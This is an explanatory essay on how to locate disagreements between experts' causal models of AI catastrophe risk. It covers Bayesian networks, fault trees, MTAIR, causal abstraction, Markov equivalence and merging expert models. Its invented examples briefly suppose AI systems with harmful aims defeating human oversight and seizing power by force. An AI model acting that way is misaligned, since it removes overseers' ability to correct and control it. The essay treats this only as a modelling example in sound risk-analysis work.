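# How to find where two experts' causal models of AI risk disagree

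## What a causal model of AI risk contains

A causal model of AI risk sets out how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might lead to a catastrophe: which conditions would have to hold, which of them cause which others, and how probable each step is. Most people who forecast such a catastrophe probably have not written down a model. They derive a probability from a picture in their heads, and these probabilities differ widely. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) gives the example of one expert answering 15% and another 80%, a spread that would be uncommon between two meteorologists forecasting rain. Discussion does not reliably close the gap, which remained even when the Forecasting Research Institute brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together.

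Comparing two experts' causal models may show why their probability estimates differ, which the estimates alone cannot do. Researchers can translate one graph into the terms of the other, count the arrows that differ, divide the gap in probability among its causes, or look for a question whose answer would change one expert's mind. With all of these methods, a difference between two graphs may not reflect a disagreement about the world, because people can draw the same belief in many ways.

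### Nodes, arrows and tables

A causal model consists of variables, arrows showing which variables directly affect which others, and rules or probabilities that specify how each variable depends on those that directly affect it. Each variable is a node in the causal graph. For instance, "Oversight fails" is a node that can be true or false. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second by some route that doesn't pass through any other node in the graph. The arrows never form a loop. The outcome is the final event whose probability the experts dispute, such as an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100.

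A four-node model shows how the parts work. Suppose an expert believes that a possible race between AI laboratories (R) would make an AI system more likely to end up with harmful aims (M) and human oversight of the system more likely to fail (O). The expert also believes that a catastrophe (X) can happen only if the system has harmful aims and oversight fails, and that it then has a 50% chance of happening. The arrows are R→M, R→O, M→X and O→X. The numbers here and below are invented.

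| Node | Nodes that point to it | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| R: labs race | none | 0.5 |
| M: harmful aims | R | 0.4 with a race, 0.2 without |
| O: oversight fails | R | 0.5 with a race, 0.3 without |
| X: catastrophe | M and O | 0.5 if M and O both hold, otherwise 0 |

Each row is a short version of a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of a node's values for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Written out in full, the table for X has four lines, and three of them are zero. To get the probability of any complete story, such as "race, harmful aims, failed oversight, catastrophe", one multiplies one entry from each table:

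P(R, M, O, X) = P(R) × P(M | R) × P(O | R) × P(X | M, O)

The vertical bar means "given". Statisticians call a graph with tables of this kind a Bayesian network. It is a causal model if its arrows represent causal effects and not just statistical dependence.

With a race, the probability of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. Without one, it is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%. The two cases are equally likely, so P(X) is 6.5%.

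The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. This graph has no arrow between M and O, so the expert is claiming that once we know whether the labs are racing, learning that a system has harmful aims should not change our estimate of whether oversight will fail. Many people would reject that claim. Someone who expects a system with harmful aims to try to defeat its overseers would draw an arrow from M to O. Missing arrows also reduce the number of probabilities the expert has to estimate. Four true-or-false variables have sixteen combinations, which would normally take fifteen separate probabilities to describe, but this graph needs only nine.

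### Seeing and doing

An intervention sets a variable from outside rather than just observing its value. Preventing a race, for example, is usually written do(R=0). One calculates the effect of an intervention by deleting every arrow that points into the variable, fixing its value, and leaving all the other tables unchanged.

No arrows point into R, so forcing a race gives the same 10% chance of catastrophe as observing one, and preventing a race gives the same 3% chance as observing that there is none.

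Failed oversight is different, because R affects it. Suppose first that somebody *observes* that oversight has failed. Failures are more common when labs race, so this observation raises the probability of a race from 50% to 62.5%. A race makes harmful aims more likely, so the probability of M rises from 30% to 32.5%. X has a 50% chance of occurring when M and O both hold, so the probability of catastrophe is half of 32.5%, or 16.25%.

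Now suppose somebody *forces* oversight to fail for reasons unrelated to competition, perhaps by dismissing the people who do it. This removes the arrow from R to O, so the failure is no longer evidence about anything upstream. The probability of a race stays at 50% and that of harmful aims at 30%, and the probability of catastrophe is 15%.

A difference of 1.25 percentage points is small, but the same arithmetic can produce large ones. Learning that a catastrophe has occurred would raise the probability of a race to about 77%, while causing one by means other than a race would leave it at 50%. Anyone weighing a policy needs to know the effect of forcing a variable to change, while a forecaster reading the news needs to know what observing a change implies. Two experts can agree on one of these questions and disagree on the other.

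### Fault trees

Engineers used fault trees, a simpler relative of causal graphs, long before anyone applied either to AI. A fault tree starts from an unwanted "top event" and works down through the events that would produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, and an OR gate joins events of which one is enough. In *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, Portinale and Bobbio (2013) analyze an industrial controller with two power supplies, three parallel processing channels and a voting device that takes the majority result. The controller loses power only if both supplies fail, so an AND gate joins those failures. The system stops if it loses power, the voting device breaks or two channels fail, so an OR gate joins those events. Using failure rates for the parts, the tree gives a 22% chance that the system will have failed after 400,000 hours.

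Any fault tree translates into a Bayesian network. In Portinale and Bobbio's procedure, each basic event becomes a node with its own probability, and an event that appears in several places on the tree becomes a single node. Each gate also becomes a node, with arrows from its inputs. The gate's conditional probability table contains only zeros and ones. The probability that an AND gate is true is 1 if all its inputs are true and 0 otherwise. For an OR gate, it is 1 if at least one input is true and 0 otherwise.

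A fault tree is therefore a special case, and the four-node model is not a fault tree, partly because its AND gate is not strict. A strict gate would make catastrophe certain whenever M and O both held, which would double P(X) to 13%. The table instead gives catastrophe a probability of 0.5 in that case. Portinale and Bobbio make a similar change to one of their gates. They add a spare power supply that is available 30% of the time, so losing both main supplies is no longer certain to stop the system.

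The other departure is that the basic events can be statistically dependent. Standard fault-tree analysis treats them as independent, which Portinale and Bobbio call the method's major weak point. M and O are dependent because they share a cause, the race. An analyst who kept the softened gate but ignored the race would multiply 0.3 by 0.4 by 0.5 and get 6% instead of 6.5%, an error that hardly matters. But if a race made harmful aims and failed oversight both certain, and its absence made both impossible, multiplying would give 12.5% when the right answer is 25%.

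Both forms appear in the AI debate. Researchers have used a fault tree to compare Nick Bostrom's and Ben Goertzel's views of superintelligence. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is close to a single AND over six propositions.

### Four places where two models can differ

Two causal models can differ in the outcome they model, the variables they include, the arrows between those variables, and the numbers they use. Changing the four-node model in each of these ways helps show the effect of each difference.

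Two experts may define the outcome differently. One may use "catastrophe" to mean that humanity permanently loses control of its future, and the other to mean that everybody dies. If both put the chance of harmful aims together with failed oversight at 13%, and both think this combination leads to loss of control half the time and to extinction one time in ten, the first expert will report 6.5% and the second 1.3%. They agree on every probability, and would find this out as soon as they asked each other about both outcomes.

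Variables are harder to judge. An expert who never thinks about racing might draw only M, O and X, with an arrow between M and O because they tend to occur together. With suitable numbers, this smaller model also yields 6.5%, but we can't use it to work out what preventing a race would achieve. Nor can we tell from the graph alone whether the expert thinks racing is harmless or had no reason to draw it.

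Suppose next that an expert thinks racing has no effect on oversight, deletes the arrow from R to O, and keeps the overall chance of failed oversight at 40%. The total risk only falls from 6.5% to 6%, so comparing totals could miss the deleted arrow. But preventing a race now leaves a risk of 4% instead of 3%. The risk is also now 15% whether we observe oversight failing or force it to fail, because a failure is no longer evidence of a race.

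The most familiar disagreements are about numbers. An expert who accepts the whole graph but thinks harmful aims are twice as likely, with or without a race, would put the risk at 13%.

A difference between two models is a real disagreement if both experts understand some question about an observation or an intervention the same way, but their models imply different answers to it. The deleted arrow is a real disagreement because the experts give different answers about preventing a race, and the doubled numbers are one too. Other differences are only in how the graphs are drawn, and they disappear once someone translates one graph into the other's variables and level of detail. The two meanings of "catastrophe" are a difference of this kind, and the missing race node may or may not be.

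Professional modellers highly value this ability to expose differences. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a proposal to estimate the harm from AI systems with Bayesian networks, one of the modellers argued that an explicit structure "makes disagreements clear", which asking experts for a single total would not. Jakub Krys, defending the same approach, conceded that experts often interpret the questions differently even when the step is very narrow. Two experts can therefore put different numbers on a node either because they disagree or because they have read its label differently.

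### The shared maps of the debate

The best-known graphs of the AI risk debate map disagreements among many people rather than one expert's model. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew the earlier one for *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), to help researchers identify their disagreements and discuss them more productively. Alignment here means getting an AI system to do reliably what its overseer intends. The text lists fifteen hypotheses as questions, including whether the first AI with human-level general ability will behave like a single goal-directed agent, whether capabilities will jump suddenly, whether today's machine-learning methods will scale to that level, and whether small problems could gradually add up to a catastrophe. Arrows marked Yes, No or Defer lead from the hypotheses to other hypotheses, scenarios and research approaches.

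Cottier and Shah's diagram has no probability tables, and they warn that its arrows indicate "flows of evidence or soft relations", so it is not a causal model in the sense above. They left out premises that the field mostly accepted, and a commenter pointed out that they had also left out misuse of AI and the question of whether AI researchers will be careful by default. Another reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to humans being outcompeted economically. One of the two replied, some months after drawing it, that they could no longer be certain of the original reason, and that a different arrow the reader had suggested was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". If this diagram were compared with another arrow by arrow, some of the differences could therefore reflect decisions about legibility rather than beliefs about AI.

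The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) aimed to extend the diagram and put numbers into it. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) presented a preliminary version in July 2021. David Manheim led the project with Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year, and much of the team were volunteers.

The team built its map in Analytica, a commercial program for drawing and running quantitative decision models. Ordinary nodes stand for hypotheses or points of dispute, and "modules" are boxes that open into smaller graphs. Some modules cover inputs, such as progress in hardware and analogies with human evolution. Arrows lead from these inputs, through the possible routes to very capable AI and the speed of its later improvement, to two kinds of failure. In one, a misaligned system or a coalition of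 them gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In the other, people lose control more gradually.

An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one node changes the probability of the next, and the team said that the result was not a causal model as such. In the four-node example, such an arrow could reasonably run from O to R, because failed oversight is evidence about whether there is a race, even though it does not cause racing. A map built this way can help answer questions about observations, but it cannot reliably answer questions about interventions until somebody has established which arrows are causal.

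The team planned to ask experts for probabilities and for their views on the model's structure. Software would then draw random values for the inputs many thousands of times and count how often each catastrophe followed. Users could substitute their own estimates. But the team came to think that asking for numbers straight away would be a mistake, because a date for "high-level machine intelligence" is of little use if respondents mean different things by the phrase or doubt that it means anything. They turned instead to pile sorting, a technique from anthropology. An expert gets cards with AI safety terms on them, groups the cards in whatever way seems useful, adds any that are missing, and explains the reasons. Comparing the piles would show where experts' concepts diverged.

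This order was sensible, but the work did not get far. When the team described the method, they had tried it only on themselves and had found no good way to summarise the results other than long qualitative discussion. Englander wrote in a forum comment that the project had not yet got to much of the quantitative part or to the formal elicitation. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), presents an "initial software-based implementation" that can accept probability estimates.

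In 2023, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, written as part of MTAIR, provided numbers for a narrower model. It puts Carlsmith's six propositions into an Analytica model of about 150 objects. Its expert estimates come from reviews of Carlsmith's report that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had already commissioned. The median reviewer's probability of existential catastrophe is 9.15%. A few reviewers have no figure because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question. A table of probabilities leaves their entries blank and can't show that they disagreed with the structure.

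The hope behind the 2023 model rests partly on a precedent from California, where 22 organisations had been deadlocked for decades over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that a shared model focused discussion on specific assumptions and options, and that 20 of the 22 ended up backing the same plan. This is encouraging, but the account comes from people who favour the method, and the parties could study platforms that already existed. Most nodes on a map of AI risk represent things that cannot yet be studied that way.

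MTAIR seems to have wound down after that. By May 2024 Sammy Martin, one of its contributors, was using the description "formerly of the MTAIR project". *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis by Meyer (2025), presents a successor called AMTAIR, which uses language models to extract a Bayesian network from a written argument, first the structure and then the probabilities. The motive, given in the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, was that each hand-built model took 200 to 400 hours of expert time by Meyer's estimate, and updating one meant rebuilding most of it. The chapter also says MTAIR gathered probabilities through structured expert interviews, which is hard to reconcile with the team's own account. Meyer reports cutting weeks of work to minutes, but describes the extraction as imperfect and its validation as preliminary.

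## When two different graphs make the same claims

Two people who map AI risk independently will almost never draw the same graph, even if they agree about everything. To check whether a difference matters, an analyst first matches the variables, such as "labs race" in one graph and "developers compete" in the other, if both experts agree that the phrases mean the same thing. The analyst then compares what the two models predict for the same observations and interventions. The disagreement is real if any of these predictions differ.

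### Why compare answers rather than arrows

An arrow on its own tells us little, because whether one variable affects another "directly" depends on which other variables are in the graph (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). Adding a variable that lies between a cause and its effect replaces one arrow with two, though nobody has changed their mind about the world. An arrow from R to X is a claim about interventions. It means that all the other variables can be fixed at some values where changing R would still change X.

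*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) counts two models of a system as consistent if they agree about the effects of interventions. To find where experts disagree about AI risk, we also need to ask about observations, because the probability of catastrophe that an expert quotes is a claim about what we should expect to see if nobody intervenes.

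Two models can agree on every such question and still explain the world differently. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example about a bet. Somebody offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing tails would not have improved your chances before the flip, so the effect of intervening on your guess is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. What would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen, is a counterfactual question.

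In an invented example, two experts differ in only this way. Both think that 10% of AI projects end in disaster, with or without a safety audit. One thinks audits do nothing, while the other thinks an audit rescues every project that would have failed without one but ruins an equal number of others by giving their staff false confidence. They agree that audits leave the failure rate unchanged, but after a disaster at a project that had no audit, they disagree about whether an audit would have prevented it. No experiment on the failure rate can decide between them, because no project can be observed both with and without an audit. Wang and colleagues note that even data from a randomised experiment cannot reveal how the two possible results for the same case are related.

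By the test above, these two experts have no real disagreement. But the expert who thinks audits rescue some projects and ruin others presumably has some idea which are which. Perhaps audits help careless teams and harm careful ones. Once both experts accept "careless team" as a variable, they give different answers about what an audit would do to a careless team, so by the same test their disagreement is real. In the bet, which side the coin lands on is this kind of variable.

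If nobody can name such a variable, the difference doesn't affect the forecast or any choice of policy. It may still matter for blame, and Wang and colleagues point out that counterfactuals are central to legal reasoning. Some philosophers would also find the test too coarse because they think causation consists of physical processes or mechanisms, not of what makes a difference to what. Ignoring these distinctions seems acceptable when the argument is about how likely a catastrophe is and how to make it less likely.

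### Level of detail

In the four-node model, a race (R) affects harmful aims (M) and failed oversight (O), which together can cause catastrophe (X). An expert might instead draw only R→X, and think that a race has a 50% chance of happening and that catastrophe has a 10% chance with a race and a 3% chance without one. The four-node model gives the same two probabilities of catastrophe, although it has more arrows.

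The models therefore agree on everything about R and X. Both put the total risk at 6.5%, and in both, the probability that there was a race rises to about 77% if a catastrophe occurs. They differ only in that the four-node model also covers M and O. For example, it puts the risk at 15% if somebody forces oversight to fail. The short graph has no figure for that case, so the models don't disagree about it.

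Rubenstein and colleagues proved a general version of this result. We can drop any variable from a loop-free model without losing causal information about the others, as long as nobody will intervene on the variable we drop. The short graph is therefore as good as the long one if the two experts are discussing a treaty against racing, but it can't show the effect of a law that would strengthen oversight directly, because it leaves oversight out.

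Now suppose the expert with the short graph says 20% instead of 10%. The conflict is real, because the models give different answers about what a race would do. But the short graph can't show where the conflict arises, and several beliefs would produce the same 20%:

| What the expert may believe about a race | Chance that oversight fails in a race | Risk in a race if somebody forces oversight to fail |
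|---|---|---|
| Harmful aims have a probability of 0.8, not 0.4 | 50% | 40% |
| Oversight always fails | 100% | 20% |
| Systems with harmful aims always defeat oversight | 70% | 20% |

The last of these would need an extra arrow from M to O. The expert might also believe in a route from racing to catastrophe that involves neither M nor O, such as a war between the states that host the labs. Only further questions about M and O, or about routes that bypass them, would show which belief is responsible.

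Researchers call the relation between a detailed model and a coarser one causal abstraction. Rubenstein and colleagues define a version of it, the exact transformation, using two translations. One of them, τ, turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one. Here it keeps the values of R and X and discards those of M and O. The other, ω, turns each permitted intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. If P gives the detailed model's probabilities and Q the coarse model's, the requirement is that for every permitted intervention i:

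τ(P under do(i)) = Q under do(ω(i))

In words, intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying it must give the same probabilities as simplifying first and then intervening. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the equation also covers what we should expect to observe. The translation must also preserve which interventions build on which others. Without that rule, leaving one model alone could correspond to intervening on the other.

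Cholesterol research shows what happens when no such translation exists. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and trials that used diet to raise it reached opposite conclusions about whether this was harmful. Rubenstein and colleagues explain that total cholesterol is the sum of two types with opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the patient, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect to measure. Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that averaging many small causes into one works in a simple linear model if each cause has the same total effect. A node such as "openness" in a graph of AI risk may well fail this condition if it covers both publishing safety research and releasing the weights of dangerous models. Two experts who disagree about the effect of openness could then be in the same position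 as the cholesterol researchers who reached opposite conclusions.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) points out a loophole in the definition, which lets people choose the two translations separately. Suppose one expert thinks oversight fails exactly when labs race, and another thinks the two are unrelated. We could translate "force a race" in the first expert's model as "force a race and force oversight to fail" in the second's, and "prevent a race" as "prevent a race and force oversight to succeed." If we permit no other interventions, the two models agree perfectly. Nobody would accept this translation as fair, because it uses a second intervention to make up for the missing causal link.

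Beckers and Halpern close the loophole by letting the translation of states determine the translation of interventions. Their example is an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where a campaign can run either of two advertisements. The coarse model records each group's total vote and who won. Setting a whole group's votes corresponds to an intervention on the coarse model, but changing one person's vote does not. They also require every coarse state to correspond to some detailed state, and the two models to match whatever probabilities the background factors have.

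The short graph meets their standard for an abstraction if we rule out interventions on M and O, but it does not meet the stronger version, which permits every intervention that has a coarse counterpart. Its 10% would also be out of date if new evidence halved the probability of harmful aims, and nothing in the graph would show why. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report that there is still no consensus about which notion of abstraction suits which situation. I expect two experts with a dozen variables each to spend most of their effort agreeing on the translation, whichever definition they use.

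### Same records, different effects

Two graphs can also have the same variables at the same level of detail, fit all the same data, and still conflict. Take only R and M. In the four-node model racing makes harmful aims more likely. Another expert might draw the arrow the other way, perhaps because ruthless systems win customers and so push rival labs to hurry. With suitable tables, both models imply the same records:

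- a race and harmful aims, 20% of the time
- a race without harmful aims, 30%
- harmful aims without a race, 10%
- neither, 40%

For the arrow R→M, these figures come from a 50% chance of a race and a probability of harmful aims of 0.4 with a race and 0.2 without. For M→R, they come from a 30% chance of harmful aims and a probability of racing of about 0.67 with harmful aims and 0.43 without. Both models fit past cases equally well, so the experts can't settle their disagreement by observing more cases without intervening. But if somebody prevents a race, the probability of harmful aims falls to 0.2 in the first model and stays at 0.3 in the second.

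Statisticians call two graphs Markov equivalent if they imply the same pattern of dependence and independence among their variables. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs without loops are equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same unlinked common effects. An unlinked common effect is a variable with arrows from two others that have no arrow between them. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives the theorem in its modern form.

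Common effects matter because they produce a distinctive pattern in the data. If A and C both cause B and have no other connection, they are independent until we learn the value of B, which generally makes them dependent. If the arrows instead run A→B→C, or from B to both A and C, then A and C are dependent until we learn B, and then become independent. We can therefore use data to distinguish a common effect from a chain or a common cause, but not to tell the last two apart.

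In the four-node model, X is an unlinked common effect of M and O, so the arrows into X cannot be reversed. The links between R and the other two are less secure. We can reverse either of them, though not both, because that would make R a new common effect. This gives three equivalent graphs:

| Arrows among R, M and O | Total risk | Risk if we observe that there is no race | Risk if somebody prevents a race |
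|---|---|---|---|
| R→M and R→O | 6.5% | 3% | 3% |
| M→R and R→O | 6.5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| O→R and R→M | 6.5% | 3% | 4% |

Three experts could hold these models, report the same total, and agree on how to interpret every piece of news, yet expect a treaty to cut the risk by different amounts. Comparing their forecasts would never reveal this disagreement.

If we add an arrow between M and O to represent systems that try to defeat their overseers, the directions of the arrows become harder to determine. X is then no longer an *unlinked* common effect, and R, M and O form a triangle. Even if we insist that catastrophe comes last, we can arrange the triangle's arrows in six ways without creating a loop, and all six graphs are equivalent. Psychologists have the same problem with a standard three-variable model in which one variable affects another both directly and through a third. Cintron and Thoemmes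 argue in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class* that the equivalence complicates any causal reading of that model.

Hidden common causes also complicate the check. *Towards Characterizing Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs with Latent Variables* (2012) explains that, for a type of graph that allows for them, the conditions in Verma and Pearl's theorem are necessary but no longer sufficient for two graphs to make the same claims. Two experts who suspect that something outside their graphs causes both racing and poor oversight would need a stricter test.

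Whether a reversed arrow is a real disagreement also depends on what the experts meant by it. If they used arrows only for statistical dependence, as the MTAIR team did, the three graphs in the table represent the same beliefs. If they meant causes, timing may help show which direction is right, because harmful aims that appear only after a race has started cannot have caused it. Otherwise the experts need evidence from an intervention, such as a rule that slowed some laboratories but not other, similar ones.

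### Merging models that fit together

Nobody can check every possible question about two large graphs by hand. In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) offer a method that works through the graphs one variable at a time. They imagine a policymaker who has several experts' models but not the data behind them, and who wants to know which models can be combined. The models are deterministic, so the values of the background factors fix the values of all the other variables. To represent uncertainty, the policymaker later assigns a probability to each model.

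One model "dominates" another for a variable C if, roughly, it gives the same account of C in at least as much detail. A detailed model dominates a simpler one for C if three conditions hold.

1. Go backwards along the arrows from C in the detailed model, and stop on each path at the first variable that the simpler model also contains. The variables reached this way are exactly those that point to C in the simpler model.
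2. Every background factor that affects C in the detailed model does so through one of those variables.
3. Whatever values we force on the other variables that the models share, C takes the same value in both.

Suppose, in a version of the race example without chance, that harmful aims and failed oversight each occur exactly when labs race, and that catastrophe occurs exactly when both are present. If we trace back from X in the four-node graph, we pass M and O, which the short graph lacks, and stop at R. R is the only variable that points to X in the short graph, so the first condition holds. Nothing reaches X except through R, and X follows from R in the same way in both graphs, so the other conditions also hold and the four-node model dominates.

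Suppose that a training accident can also produce harmful aims and make oversight fail, even without a race. Catastrophe could then depend on something other than R, which the short graph could not explain, so the strict conditions fail. Alrajeh and colleagues relax these conditions by giving such factors default values, assuming that the expert who omitted them was working where they did not vary. If accidents are normally absent, the two models agree again under normal conditions.

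Two models are fully compatible if every variable they share has the same possible values in both, and one of the models dominates for that variable, though not necessarily the same model for each variable. The merged model takes the rule for each shared variable from the dominant model and keeps the variables that only one expert included. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that merging two compatible models never creates a loop, and that anything upstream of a variable in an expert's model is still upstream of it in the merged model. Every statement about an expert's own variables, including statements about interventions, also keeps its truth value as long as the factors that expert omitted have their default values.

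Combining the experts' models lets the policymaker answer questions that neither expert could answer alone. In one example from Alrajeh and colleagues, a criminologist's model covers how arrest policy affects domestic violence and how violence leads to arrests, while another covers how an arrest affects later violence through formal and informal sanctions. The combined graph runs from the policy to repeat offences. Alrajeh and colleagues also avoid an earlier impossibility theorem about merging causal judgments by requiring the models to be compatible before they merge them.

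When models are incompatible, we can use the conditions to work out what to ask. Suppose two experts on famine agree that rainfall affects the harvest and that the harvest affects famine. One thinks political conflict causes famine only by damaging the harvest, and the other thinks conflict causes famine directly and doesn't affect the harvest. Neither model dominates for the harvest or for famine, so we can ask both experts whether ending the conflict would improve the harvest, and whether it would reduce famine if the harvest were held constant. They give opposite answers to both questions, so they really disagree.

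Two models can be incompatible without disagreeing, as a case about radicalisation in American prisons shows. Alrajeh and colleagues built two models from a published study, one for a prison at Camp Hill in Pennsylvania and the other for the Texas prison system. In both models, radicalisation depends by the same rule on three factors: disorder in the prison, the boundary between the prison and radical communities outside, and missionary leadership inside it. The Pennsylvania model dominates for the boundary and the leadership, but neither model dominates for disorder. The Pennsylvania model attributes disorder to corrupt staff, lax management and inmates' freedom to move around, while the Texas model attributes it to rapid growth in inmate numbers, the use of inmates to keep order, and deprivation caused by unpaid work and limited contact with visitors.

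The models are not fully compatible, but Alrajeh and colleagues doubt that the experts disagree. The experts may have concentrated on different causes, and a richer model might include all six, but neither expert has said how the six would work together. A weaker notion, partial compatibility, allows the models to be merged but leaves the rule for disorder undefined for some combinations of causes, so some questions about the merged model have no answer.

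The alternative is decomposition, which divides each model into blocks so that no arrow runs from a later block back to an earlier one. Each prison model splits into blocks for disorder, the boundary, leadership and radicalisation. The two boundary blocks are fully compatible. If radicalisation requires all three factors, a policymaker can conclude that changing the rules on religious services or distinctive street clothing could reduce it in either model, without deciding what causes disorder. Similarly, two AI experts who disagree only about why labs race could still agree about what better oversight would achieve.

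The conflict over disorder could also arise because disorder has different causes in Pennsylvania and Texas, in which case both models would be right. Two AI experts may likewise disagree without realising that one is thinking of American companies this decade and the other of a Chinese state project in the next. The method can't detect this because it treats variables with the same name as the same variable.

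### Causes rejected and causes overlooked

The method also treats every missing arrow as a denial. If both models contain temperature and one has no arrow from it to a reaction, Alrajeh and colleagues assume that expert believes temperature has no direct effect on the reaction. But the expert often never considered the possibility. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, therefore add a "focus function" to each model, which lists the possible causes the expert considered for each variable. A missing arrow then counts as a denial only if the expert considered that cause.

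Their example involves a chemical reaction between two substances, A and B. One chemist specialises in the reaction and models it as needing at least 9 units of A and B in total when freezing, 5 when cool and 4 when hot. The other specialises in how B forms, and has found that freezing conditions add 2 units of it. The first chemist never considered whether temperature affects B, while the second never considered whether it affects the reaction and assumes the threshold is always 5.

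Without the focus function, the models conflict. With 3 units of each substance in freezing conditions, there is no reaction under one model and a reaction under the other. But the specialist in B has no view about freezing reactions, only a rule that leaves temperature out. A test for real disagreement should therefore count a model's answer as the expert's only if the expert considered the causes involved.

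Friedenberg and Halpern resolve such cases with a relation they call "can explain". One model can explain another for a variable C if C has the same possible values in both, the first expert considered every cause of C that the second did, and, for every result the second model gives for C, some setting of the background factors in the first model would lead to the same result. The reaction specialist's model can explain the other chemist's threshold of 5, because anyone would see that threshold in cool conditions. The other chemist's model can explain the reaction specialist's rule for B, which holds whenever it isn't freezing.

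The combined model takes each rule from the chemist who looked more widely, so temperature affects both B and the reaction. Unlike the predictions of a merger of fully compatible models, its predictions can differ from the experts'. Suppose the conditions are freezing, the raw materials would normally yield 3 units of B, and somebody adds 4 units of A. The reaction specialist would count 7 units and expect no reaction. In the combined model, the cold raises B to 5 units, the total reaches 9 and the reaction occurs. With 3 units of A instead, the total is 8 and there is no reaction, although the specialist in B would expect one. Both chemists can learn from the combined model, which may be a more realistic picture of what happens when experts share what they know.

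The relation can hold too easily. A model with enough adjustable background factors can "explain" almost anything if its settings can change for each result. Friedenberg and Halpern count how many settings an explanation needs, and suggest giving complicated combinations less weight or rejecting them. Their method can also combine two loop-free models into one with a loop, which could happen with the experts who draw R→M and M→R. If each considered and rejected the other's arrow, they disagree about what preventing a race would do. If neither thought of the other's arrow, each model can explain the other for one variable, and in the combined model racing and harmful aims cause each other. That might be true as a feedback over several years, but the experts would have to redraw the graph with separate nodes for earlier and later races.

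### What the methods ask of experts

Experts on AI risk rarely supply what these methods need. Checking compatibility requires a rule for each variable that covers every combination of its causes, even combinations nobody expects. Open Philanthropy's reviewers gave a probability for each of Carlsmith's six propositions, assuming the earlier ones were true. Those figures are enough to calculate an overall probability, but they don't show what a reviewer thinks would happen to a later step if somebody prevented an earlier one. The check also requires arrows that represent causes, which neither Cottier and Shah's diagram nor the MTAIR map provides, and default values for whatever the experts left out.

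The focus function may be the hardest to obtain, because published graphs almost never record the causes their makers rejected. Cottier and Shah left out at least one weak arrow to save space, so a missing arrow in their diagram could mean that they rejected the link, thought it too weak to draw, or never considered it. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest asking the modeller or looking at which experiments the modeller has published, but there are few experiments on AI catastrophe. Asking about every unlinked pair is impractical for a large graph. The four-node graph has only two such pairs, R with X and M with O, but a graph of 150 nodes has 11,175 pairs in total, most of them probably unlinked.

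Comparing two experts' models takes much less work than documenting either one in full. An interviewer can match the variables, list the arrows that only one expert drew, and ask the other expert whether they had considered each one. The other expert can decide whether to add an arrow they had not thought of or, if they had rejected it, say what they would expect to happen if somebody changed the cause and held everything else constant.

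## When experts use different concepts

The variables in two experts' graphs may not match. One expert may have a node for "takeover" where the other has two nodes, each covering some of the same events and some different ones. The experts may be using different words for the same expectations. But they may also have chosen different concepts because they believe different things about the world, in which case relabelling the nodes won't make the graphs match.

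### Banning the disputed word

William James told a story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2011) uses the story in *Verbal Disputes* to introduce his account, in which a dispute over a sentence is verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about the meaning of some word in it.

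People are often bad at defining their own words, so Chalmers offers a test that doesn't require definitions. The two experts stop using the suspect word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about, where resolving that disagreement would resolve at least part of the original one. If there is such a sentence, they should argue about it instead, and if it contains another suspect word, they should ban that too. If there isn't one, the dispute was probably verbal.

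Suppose expert A puts the chance of an AI takeover this century at 22% and expert B puts it at 10%. When they can't use the word "takeover", they describe three events. For simplicity, we assume at most one of these events will happen. The numbers are invented.

| Event | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system seizes power by force | 12% | 4% |
| People seize power by force, using AI that obeys them | 6% | 6% |
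| People gradually hand decisions to AI until they cannot take them back | 10% | 10% |

A used "takeover" for any outcome that leaves AI in charge, so A added the top and bottom rows. B used it for any seizure of power by force and added the top two. With B's meaning, A would have said 18%. So 4 points of the 12-point gap come from the different meanings of "takeover", and the other 8 come from a real disagreement about whether an AI system will seize power by force. Chalmers calls such disputes partly verbal. He notes that agreement can be verbal too. For example, two experts who both say 10% may be adding different rows.

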